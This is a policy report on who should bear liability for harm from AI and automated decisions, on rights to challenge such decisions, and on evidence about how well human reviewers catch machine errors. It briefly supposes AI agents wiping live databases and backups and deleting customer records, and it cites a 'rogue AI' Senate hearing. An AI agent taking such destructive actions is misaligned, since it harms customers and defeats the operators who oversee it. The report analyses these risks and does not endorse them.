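### Should the provider pay instead?

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate". It makes sense to start with the provider, because only the provider can retrain the model, and it sees failures across thousands of customers, while each operator may see only one. Large providers can afford to pay, whereas an operator such as a small letting agency might go bankrupt after one serious claim and cannot inspect the model's training.

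A provider does not decide what access operators give its model. One operator might give an agent a billing key that expires after an hour, while another gives the same agent the company's administrator password. If the provider pays for every accident and cannot tell the two operators apart, it will charge both the same higher price, and the careless one will have no reason to limit the agent's access.

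A study of small aircraft suggests that owners and pilots take more care when they can't expect compensation from the manufacturer. In 1994 the United States largely ended manufacturers' liability for accidents in small planes more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that planes became less likely to crash once they passed that age limit. The result applies best to operators that control the agent's access and would suffer the loss themselves, as pilots do. It applies less to harm to strangers, where both provider and operator could remain careless unless someone made them pay.

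Opponents of provider liability also worry about its economic cost. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. This objection is fair if providers must pay for every harmful use of a general-purpose model, including uses they could not have anticipated. It is weaker if they are liable for a known fault that they could have fixed cheaply.

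A better rule divides the cost according to what each company controls. If an agent regularly confuses cents with euros, the provider should pay, because it can correct the fault for everyone. If the agent wipes a live database and its backups because the operator gave it access to both, the operator should bear most of the cost. A court could let victims who cannot tell which company was at fault recover the full amount from either one, and leave the companies to divide it afterwards.

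American discrimination law is moving in this direction for decisions about people. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court allowed a job applicant to pursue a claim that the company selling the screening software was itself liable as the employers' agent. The employers can be liable too. Providers will still try to pass the cost back by contract. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", which shows that its drafters considered such terms a problem.

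### What liability has done in medicine

No published study appears to show whether liability makes operators of AI systems more careful. Hawley told a Senate hearing that companies would "maybe" be more attentive if they expected to be liable, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, but this is a prediction. OpenAI and several banks tightened their safeguards after the Hugging Face attack, but they also had customers, regulators and their own systems to worry about, so it's unclear how much liability influenced them.

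Medicine offers the most evidence. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 American studies, most of which found no link between a greater risk of being sued and better care. Doctors usually have insurance, and their premiums often depend more on their specialty and location than on their own record, so a careful surgeon may pay about as much as a careless one.

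Some later evidence suggests that liability does make care safer. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, compared hospitals in five states that had capped certain malpractice damages with hospitals elsewhere. Preventable injuries gradually became more common after the caps. Hospitals may respond to liability even where individual doctors do not, because a hospital can change procedures and staffing. A company that runs an AI system can also make such changes.

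Liability can also change conduct without making anyone safer. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studied US military hospitals, where active-duty service members could not sue over their treatment but relatives treated there could. Doctors treated patients who could not sue about 5% less intensively, and those patients' outcomes were not measurably worse. The extra treatment given to patients who could sue seems to have protected the doctors more than the patients.

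Claims can also help by showing what goes wrong. In the 1980s American anaesthetists began to collect closed malpractice claims from insurers and found many injuries from breathing problems that better monitoring could have caught. The profession adopted monitoring standards at around the same time, and anaesthesia became much safer. New equipment arrived in the same years, so we cannot attribute all of the improvement to the study of claims. AI insurers could do something similar if they pooled their claims, and agents' logs would often record the error more exactly than a patient's chart does.

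But fear of lawsuits can make companies reluctant to collect such records, just as it may discourage New York employers from publishing bias audits. An operator that measures how many errors its reviewers miss creates evidence against itself. Rules that require logs and count missing evidence against the company reduce the benefit of not measuring those errors.

The medical evidence makes it plausible that liability would change how operators behave, especially large ones that pay their own losses. It gives much less reason to expect them to choose the precautions that prevent the most harm. Operators may prefer precautions that are easy to show to a judge over ones that work.

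### When the nearest person takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of these accidents focused on the operators and pilots, although the design of the systems had made their jobs much harder.

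The Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, partly fits the idea. In March 2018 a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. US safety investigators found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one.

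The investigators named the safety driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Uber paid a settlement to Herzberg's family, but prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but Uber had given one person the dull job of watching a system that rarely needed her, and had removed other protection against her lapses.

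A company can be held liable for harm even when the person using its product is mostly at fault. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. In August 2025, a Florida jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla, concluding that the company could have done more to prevent the crash. The verdict required Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla contested it.

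A person who approves an AI agent's actions can easily end up in Vasquez's position. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. If one of those commands had wiped a real database, a named person would have been on record as approving it. Dismissing that person would do little good if most replacements would have approved it too. Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified at a Senate hearing in September 2026 that agents work so fast and do so much that detailed human supervision is often impossible (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

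### Buying a signature instead of a safeguard

An operator may even profit from putting someone in that position. In the earlier example, a €40,000 safeguard prevents €100,000 of expected harm. Suppose the operator would have to pay for all of that harm. Instead of buying the safeguard, it could spend €5,000 to have an employee or customer sign off each decision after a quick look. This review catches no errors, but suppose it lets the operator avoid 70% of the compensation.

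| Choice | Cost of the measure | Compensation the operator pays | Total cost to the operator | Harm that still occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | €0 | €100,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Safeguard | €40,000 | €0 | €40,000 | €0 |
| Signature | €5,000 | €30,000 | €35,000 | €100,000 |

The operator saves €5,000 by choosing the signature, and other people lose €70,000. At these costs, the signature is cheaper for the operator whenever it lets them avoid more than 65% of the compensation. Stricter liability alone does not solve this. If all compensation doubled and the same signature also worked against the larger claims, it would still be cheaper whenever it let the operator avoid more than 82.5% of them.

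How much an approval protects the operator depends partly on who gives it. An employer normally has to pay for its employees' carelessness at work, so an employee's approval does not shift the loss to the employee, though it may help the employer argue in a negligence case that it took reasonable care. A customer's approval can protect the operator more. If an agent asks a customer to confirm a payment and the customer misses the wrong account number, the operator can blame the customer for part of the loss or rely on a contract that makes the customer check everything. Providers can likewise shift responsibility to operators by selling a system on the condition that the operator's staff review every output.

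Some of the new rules make this harder. The Munich court did not let Google rely on its users to check the summaries, and the EU directive stops manufacturers from using a contract to avoid liability to an injured person. Italian courts can ask for the records of human oversight, which might show that a reviewer approved 400 decisions in an hour. The reviewer's signature loses most of its value to the operator if a court uses those records to ask how many wrong decisions the reviewer ever stopped.

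## What does a right to challenge a decision correct?

A right to challenge a decision can get the decision itself changed, whereas compensation comes after the damage. It also lets the affected person supply facts about their own case that the operator often has no way of finding out. The four main rights are notice, explanation, human review and appeal to an independent body.

### What each right brings to light

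Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications and refuses a woman who has just returned from parental leave. The bank notifies her of the refusal and tells her that a model played a part. Notice alone corrects nothing, but without it she would not know there was anything to challenge.

The applicant learns from the explanation that an unpaid phone bill and a low income last year counted against her. She sees at once that the bill belongs to someone else with a similar name. The bank could not have spotted this, because the bill looked like any other entry in her file.

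Human review lets an applicant refused by a bank present new facts to someone who can change the outcome. She can show her employment contract and explain that her income was low only while she was on parental leave. But if the bank's policy is to count parental leave as unemployment, its reviewer will probably apply the policy and refuse her again. An independent body, such as a court or an ombudsman, can decide that the policy itself is unlawful.

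Bad notices can make the other rights useless. *Health Share of Oregon Did Not Always Comply*, an audit by the US health department's inspector general, estimated that 21% of the health plan's denials in 2023 broke federal or state requirements. Some notices lacked required contact information or were not in the patient's language, and others arrived late.

### What European and British law provides

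Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An operator may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Other articles entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

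The EU's Court of Justice has extended these rights in two cases about credit scores. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21, 2023), a bank refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have gotten an explanation from either company, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

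*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to know which of her data the system had used and how, in terms she could understand. A complex formula would not be enough, but the company could show how different data would have changed the result. In the bank example, that kind of explanation would tell the woman whether the phone bill had led the bank to refuse her loan. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

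In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under the new wording the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise between member states appears to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The existing wording applies unless the EU adopts a new one.

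The AI Act gives people rights even when a human makes the final decision with an AI system's help. Under Article 26(11), operators of many high-risk systems must tell affected people that the operator is using one. Under Article 86, an affected person can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The duty to tell people, like the operator's other duties, starts on 2 December 2027 for most standalone systems. The start date of Article 86 is less clear. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that define them. An operator could argue that nobody can use the right until those rules apply.

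The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Since February 2026, UK operators have been allowed to make most significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and get a human to intervene.

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives the strongest protection, but only to people who work through apps, such as delivery riders. A worker can ask the platform to explain a decision that a system made or supported, and to review it. The platform must answer a request for review within two weeks. Only a human can decide to suspend or close an account.

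| Law | Does it cover decisions that a person makes with a system's help? | Rights | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 and related articles | Only if the person's part is nominal, or they rely heavily on a score | Notice, explanation, human review | 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Only if the human involvement is not "meaningful" | Notice, explanation, human review | February 2026 |
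| AI Act, Articles 26(11) and 86 | Yes | Notice, explanation | December 2027 for notice, unclear for explanation |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes | Notice, explanation, human review | Due in national law by 2 December 2026 |

None of these creates a special tribunal for automated decisions, though people can usually complain to a regulator or go to court.

### How a nominal reviewer can remove the rights

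A right to challenge only "solely automated" decisions gives the operator a reason to add a person to the process, even if that person doesn't improve the decisions.

Say a lender makes 10,000 automated refusals a year, and 12% of the refused applicants ask for human review. If each review takes half an hour and staff cost €30 an hour, the lender pays €18,000. It could instead have a clerk click "confirm" on every refusal. At 20 seconds each, this takes about 56 hours and costs under €1,700. The lender then tells applicants that they have no right to a review because a person made the decision.

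This should fail legally, because a person who merely confirms the system's output does not count as meaningful involvement. But a rejected applicant sees only the lender's letter and cannot find out how long the clerk spent on the case. A single applicant would also have little chance of getting a regulator to fine the lender. The Dutch regulator fined Uber in 2026 for fully automated decisions about drivers, a fine Uber is appealing. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the case began with a complaint involving 171 drivers and a human rights organisation.

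Under the SCHUFA judgment, a lender that relies on an outside score gains less by having a clerk confirm it, because the score itself can count as the decision. A rule that also covered assisted decisions, as the Platform Work Directive does, would remove more of the incentive to add a clerk, because the lender would owe an explanation and a review either way.

### How many wrong decisions appeals correct

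The best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers require advance approval for many treatments. They make some of these decisions with AI and some without, so the figures show how people use appeals, not how often AI makes mistakes.

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the American health policy organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials, or about 380,000. About 3.6 million denials went unchallenged.

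Suppose 2,000 of an insurer's 10,000 denials are wrong. If 12% of the people wrongly denied appeal, and 80% of them win, the insurer corrects 192 errors and 1,808 stand. If all of those appeals succeeded, the insurer would correct only 48 more. If twice as many people appealed and 80% still won, it would correct another 192.

The high success rate doesn't prove that most denials are wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and KFF notes that some first requests may have lacked the right paperwork. If every reversal corrected an error and every denial upheld on appeal was right, the overall error rate could be anywhere from about 9%, if no unchallenged denial was wrong, to about 98%, if all of them were. An insurer could narrow this range by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of denials that nobody appealed. If they reviewed 400 and found 80 wrong, the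 insurer could estimate the error rate for unchallenged denials at 20%, give or take about four percentage points.

Results vary greatly by type of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the inspector general's figures for care after a hospital stay. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Type of care | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed |
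|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Patients denied a stay in a nursing facility almost always won if they appealed, but so few appealed that more than four in five denials stood. An insurer can profit from this even if it loses nearly every appeal. A nursing stay costs the public programme about $16,000 on average. If an insurer wrongly refused 1,000 such stays, it would pay for 171 and avoid paying for 829, saving about $13 million. The true saving would be smaller, because insurers may approve cheaper care instead, such as therapy at home.

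Outside review can affect an insurer's decision even in cases the reviewer never hears. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an outside reviewer, and losing there harms the insurer's public quality rating. KFF suggests that some insurers may therefore prefer to reverse a denial before it gets that far. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that large Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in 2025. The rate was 47% in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43% on the federally run insurance marketplace, neither of which has automatic outside review. The patients and treatments also differ, so outside review may explain only part of the gap. The 67% does not show that appeals became less successful after 2024, when the figure was 80.7%,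 because the two figures cover different insurers and requests.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action that began in November 2023.

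The case concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with about six million others in a database. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement, and that staff who departed from the estimates risked losing their jobs. UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson told Becker's that the tool is a guide for planning care and does not make coverage decisions (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

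The "90% error rate" claimed in the lawsuit and often quoted in news reports is the share of challenged denials that were eventually reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so the figure shows little about the other 99.8%. Better evidence comes from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026. It found that naviHealth handled half of all requests for nursing facilities in June 2024 and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers handled requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed. The inspector general did not establish whether nH Predict had caused the denials.

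Winning an appeal may not settle the matter even for the person who wins, because the insurer can issue a new denial that the patient must also appeal. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth sent patients a new denial as soon as they had overturned the last one. Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) cites a nursing home owner who helped residents appeal against their insurers up to 12 times to continue their stays, "winning every time".

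The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth paid the few insurance claims that reached the last stages of appeal. Patients normally have to complete a four-level appeals process before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota excused them in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), reasoning that if the allegations were true, hardly any insurance claim could get through all four levels. The court dismissed most of their legal claims because federal law overrides them, but let them argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

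### Robodebt, where the wins changed nothing

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic and no AI. The government took a benefit recipient's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and demanded money back if the result was higher than the earnings the person had declared.

Say someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and lived on benefits for the other half. Their yearly average was A$1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation treated them as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight they were on benefits. They then had to find old payslips to disprove a debt they did not owe.

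People who appealed could win, but a win cancelled only their own debt. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and other people could not cite his ruling because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. When Madeleine Masterton took her debt to the Federal Court in 2019, the government recalculated it as zero, which ended her case without a ruling on the method. A published ruling against the method could have ended the whole scheme.

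The government kept relying on averaging alone for more than two and a half years after Carney's decision. It stopped in November 2019, just before it conceded in a second court case, brought by Deanna Amato, that her debt was unlawful. The judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021 found that the government had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 people.

### Extending one person's win to others

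The most direct remedy is automatic reconsideration. When someone wins a challenge for a reason that could apply to others, the operator has to find the similar cases and reopen them without waiting for appeals.

In the earlier example, suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 wrong denials came from one outdated rule. Individual appeals would correct about 115 of these. If the first successful appeal triggered a search that found 90% of the 1,200, the insurer would correct 1,080. Such a search works only if the operator records why it reversed each decision, and an operator that quietly pays to end a case has little reason to do so. The Platform Work Directive requires a platform that has violated a worker's rights to take steps to avoid such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it. The directive does not clearly require the platform to reopen old cases.

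Collective claims let people challenge the system instead of one result, and they can uncover evidence that no single patient would get. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed the nH Predict tool to replace doctors' decisions, how it rewarded staff who recommended care, what savings it expected and how its internal AI review board oversaw the tool. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code, data or rules.

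Lawsuits are slow. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent everyone affected. The case is due to be ready for trial in December 2027, four years after the lawsuit began and more than five after Lokken's injury. Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026) reports that patients of another insurer, Cigna, are seeking to represent three million people in a suit over an automated tool that they say unlawfully denied their claims.

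Published reversal rates would let regulators and customers see problems without a lawsuit. Since March 2026, many American health insurers have had to publish the share of appealed denials they reverse. KFF found the figures hard to use because insurers only have to report percentages for all treatments combined. A rate of 0% could mean that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed. An overall figure also hides the 95% reversal rate for nursing facilities by averaging it with lower rates for other treatments.

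A reversal rate can also mislead if it becomes a target. An insurer could lower it by making fewer wrong denials, or by rejecting more good appeals. Insurers should therefore publish the number of denials, appeals and reversals for each treatment, along with the results of independent checks on unchallenged denials.

### Harm that an appeal cannot reach

An appeal can restore a payment, but it can't make up for the time a patient spent without care. For the three types of care in the table above, a first denial delayed treatment by five to six days on average. Some plaintiffs in the nH Predict case allege that patients got worse or died after coverage ended. The court found that later payment could not repair such injuries.

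Continuing the service until the appeal is decided would prevent some of this harm. The same court had found no irreparable harm in an earlier case where benefits continued during the appeal. Insurers would pay for some unnecessary care, and more people would probably appeal, including some with weak cases. That seems acceptable where stopping care could injure someone, but less so for a disputed refund.

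A right to challenge a decision is also of little use to people who cannot see that anything went wrong. Suppose a hiring tool ranks older applicants lower. An older applicant ranked 300th out of 500 may assume that 299 people were better, and even a full explanation of her score might not reveal the problem. Only someone who could compare all 500 results, such as an auditor, would notice the pattern.

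An agent's mistake may not produce anything resembling a decision that people could challenge. When an agent deletes customers' records, the customers don't get a letter explaining how to appeal. To protect them, someone has to notice the mistake before the command runs.

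## How often do people notice when the machine is wrong?

The value of human review depends largely on two rates. The catch rate is the share of a system's wrong outputs that reviewers change or reject. The false-alarm rate is the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly change or reject. Experimenters can measure both because they know the right answers and can choose when the system gives bad advice.

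People misuse a machine's advice in three ways. A doctor may accept a wrong diagnosis from software even though the scan in front of her contradicts it (automation bias). She may reject a correct diagnosis because she distrusts software (algorithm aversion). Or she may follow the software mainly when it confirms what she already believes about a group of patients (selective adherence). An operator needs to know which of these is happening, because a warning not to trust the software could reduce automation bias but worsen algorithm aversion.

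### Accepting wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement of automation bias. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each one looked on a standard scale. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

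| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Bad advice may not explain the whole drop in accuracy, because the correct suggestions probably helped them with the other mammograms.

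*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, had nine readers look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each of these groups made only 30 such readings with the AI and 30 without, so the study is weak evidence that experience gives full protection, and the mammography results suggest that it doesn't.

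Warning people that a system is unreliable may not be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice despite such a warning.

Language models can mislead office workers in the same way. In a trial first released in 2023, 758 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group worked on business problems, some of them with help from GPT-4. The researchers included one problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong because the answer depended on details that were in interview notes but not in the spreadsheets. The consultants' judgement on tasks like this was 19 percentage points worse with AI, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), and the researchers blamed overreliance. Newer models might well solve that problem, but users still have to work out which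 tasks a model can't do, and its answers to those tasks may look as convincing as its good ones.

### Changing the wrong answers

Reviewers can also do harm by stepping in. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil, such as favourite subject and family economic status. They could get a recommended prediction from a statistical model or another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

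Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they could not adjust its predictions and about 73% of the time when they could. The adjustments raised the average error slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points.

People adjusted 63% of the recommendations, so this was not because they clicked through without thinking. But they changed only 60% of the recommendations with the largest errors, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors, and they made smaller changes to the ones with the largest errors.

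The participants probably could not detect the large errors, because they had the same nine facts as the model. If a pupil's profile misled the model, it would tend to mislead a person too. A loan officer who sees only the data that went into a credit score has the same problem, however carefully she reads it.

Another concern is that people used the model more when they could adjust it. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by researchers in the field, reports strong evidence that people accept AI more readily when a human is involved. It warns that this can create unwarranted trust if the human doesn't improve anything.

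### Following advice that fits a prejudice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a biased system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each made 12 choices between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or played a lending game, and the professionals earned more if they picked those who had done well.

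About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" system that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had. Both systems were conventional machine-learning models, not language models.

Participants followed the fair and generic systems equally, but not very closely. When a system graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The biased grades still changed whom they picked. People deciding alone somewhat favoured women, while those using the generic system favoured men. With the fair system, the gender gap disappeared but the nationality bias remained.

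Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, because most participants would have earned more by always following either system. But the reviewers still gave a biased grade enough weight to cost a woman the job. People can therefore rely on a system too little to pick the best applicants and still too much to prevent discrimination.

The evidence for selective adherence in this study is mixed. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants followed the generic system more often when it shared their preferences. But participants' own preferences affected their choices just as much when they had no system. Someone who prefers male applicants will often agree with a system that prefers them too, even if he pays no attention to it.

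Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested selective adherence more directly in three Dutch experiments that simulated a decision about teachers' contracts. In the first, 605 people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second, 904 people were more likely to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype about the teacher's group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

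The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness could fade as people forget the scandal.

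Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in any of their three experiments, but they defined it as trusting an algorithm more than a human expert. People who trusted both too much would show no automation bias by this definition and would still miss errors.

### Do written reasons help?

Language models can give a fluent written reason for every recommendation. This ought to help reviewers, who could check whether the reason is sound, but it can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

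In an experiment by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 proposals (*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, 2025). *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), an earlier paper on the experiment, describes the evaluators as 72 experts and 156 community screeners, and the proposals as entries to a global health challenge run by MIT Solve. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some also saw its written reasons. The reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendations, especially the rejections, but did not improve their decisions.

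The 2025 paper on the experiment reports that both groups with AI did better than people working alone. But a later version, quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, says that only the recommendations without reasons improved decisions. The reasons led evaluators to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel thought should advance.

Most of the deference may come from the recommendation itself. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the later version, reports that evaluators agreed with the model about 75% of the time with or without written reasons, compared with 54% for people who had not seen its recommendations. If these figures are right, removing the reasons would still leave reviewers agreeing with the model far more often than they would on their own.

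Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* that explanations from a language model made people rely somewhat more on predictions but did not change their accuracy much.

Explanations seem more useful when they reveal something a reviewer can recognise as wrong. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans using an AI's risk predictions. They overrode the AI more often when an explanation showed that it had penalised a borrower for being female or non-White. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, participants asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Chan considers this consistent with wilful ignorance.

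### A hotline where staff corrected the scores

Some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, long before today's language models, the county gave them a predictive model that used government records to score the risk in each case from 1 to 20. A software fault made some of the scores they saw too high or too low.

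*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the scores staff had seen with those a working system would have shown. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. The investigations suggest that staff were right, since social workers went on to provide services in more than half of the investigated cases whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

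Staff did less well with scores that were too high. The system marked the riskiest cases as "mandatory" to investigate, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip one. They skipped 43% of the cases marked by mistake, but they also skipped 34% of all marked cases. They would probably have skipped many of the mistaken ones even if they had no idea which ones were wrong.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff heard the call and could look up the correct records, so they had information that the faulty score did not reflect. The staff had also learned the job before the model arrived. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment had neither advantage. New staff who have only worked with the score may not do as well as colleagues who learned the job without it.

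This study looked back at real decisions and could not test which of these conditions mattered most. It also counted a score as wrong if it differed from the score the working model would have produced, and that model could be wrong about a child too.

### People with AI, compared with the better of the two

One way to judge whether review improves decisions is to compare the results of people alone, the AI alone, and people using the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that reported all three. Their second analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI. Both give differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

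| Comparison | 2024 analysis, mostly older systems | 2026 analysis, generative AI only |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually do better with AI's help than they do alone. But on average, a person and an AI working together do worse than the stronger of the two would alone.

The result depends on whether people or the AI are better at the task. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 when people were the stronger side. When the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

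Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks that the same kind of participants did with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 pictures. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they changed more of its answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

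This is a problem for human review, because organisations tend to adopt a system when it does the job better than their staff. In-Mind gives the example of an AI that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors who diagnose 80% correctly. A doctor who insisted on her own diagnosis every time they disagreed would lower accuracy to 80%. To improve on 90%, she has to know which disagreements she is right about.

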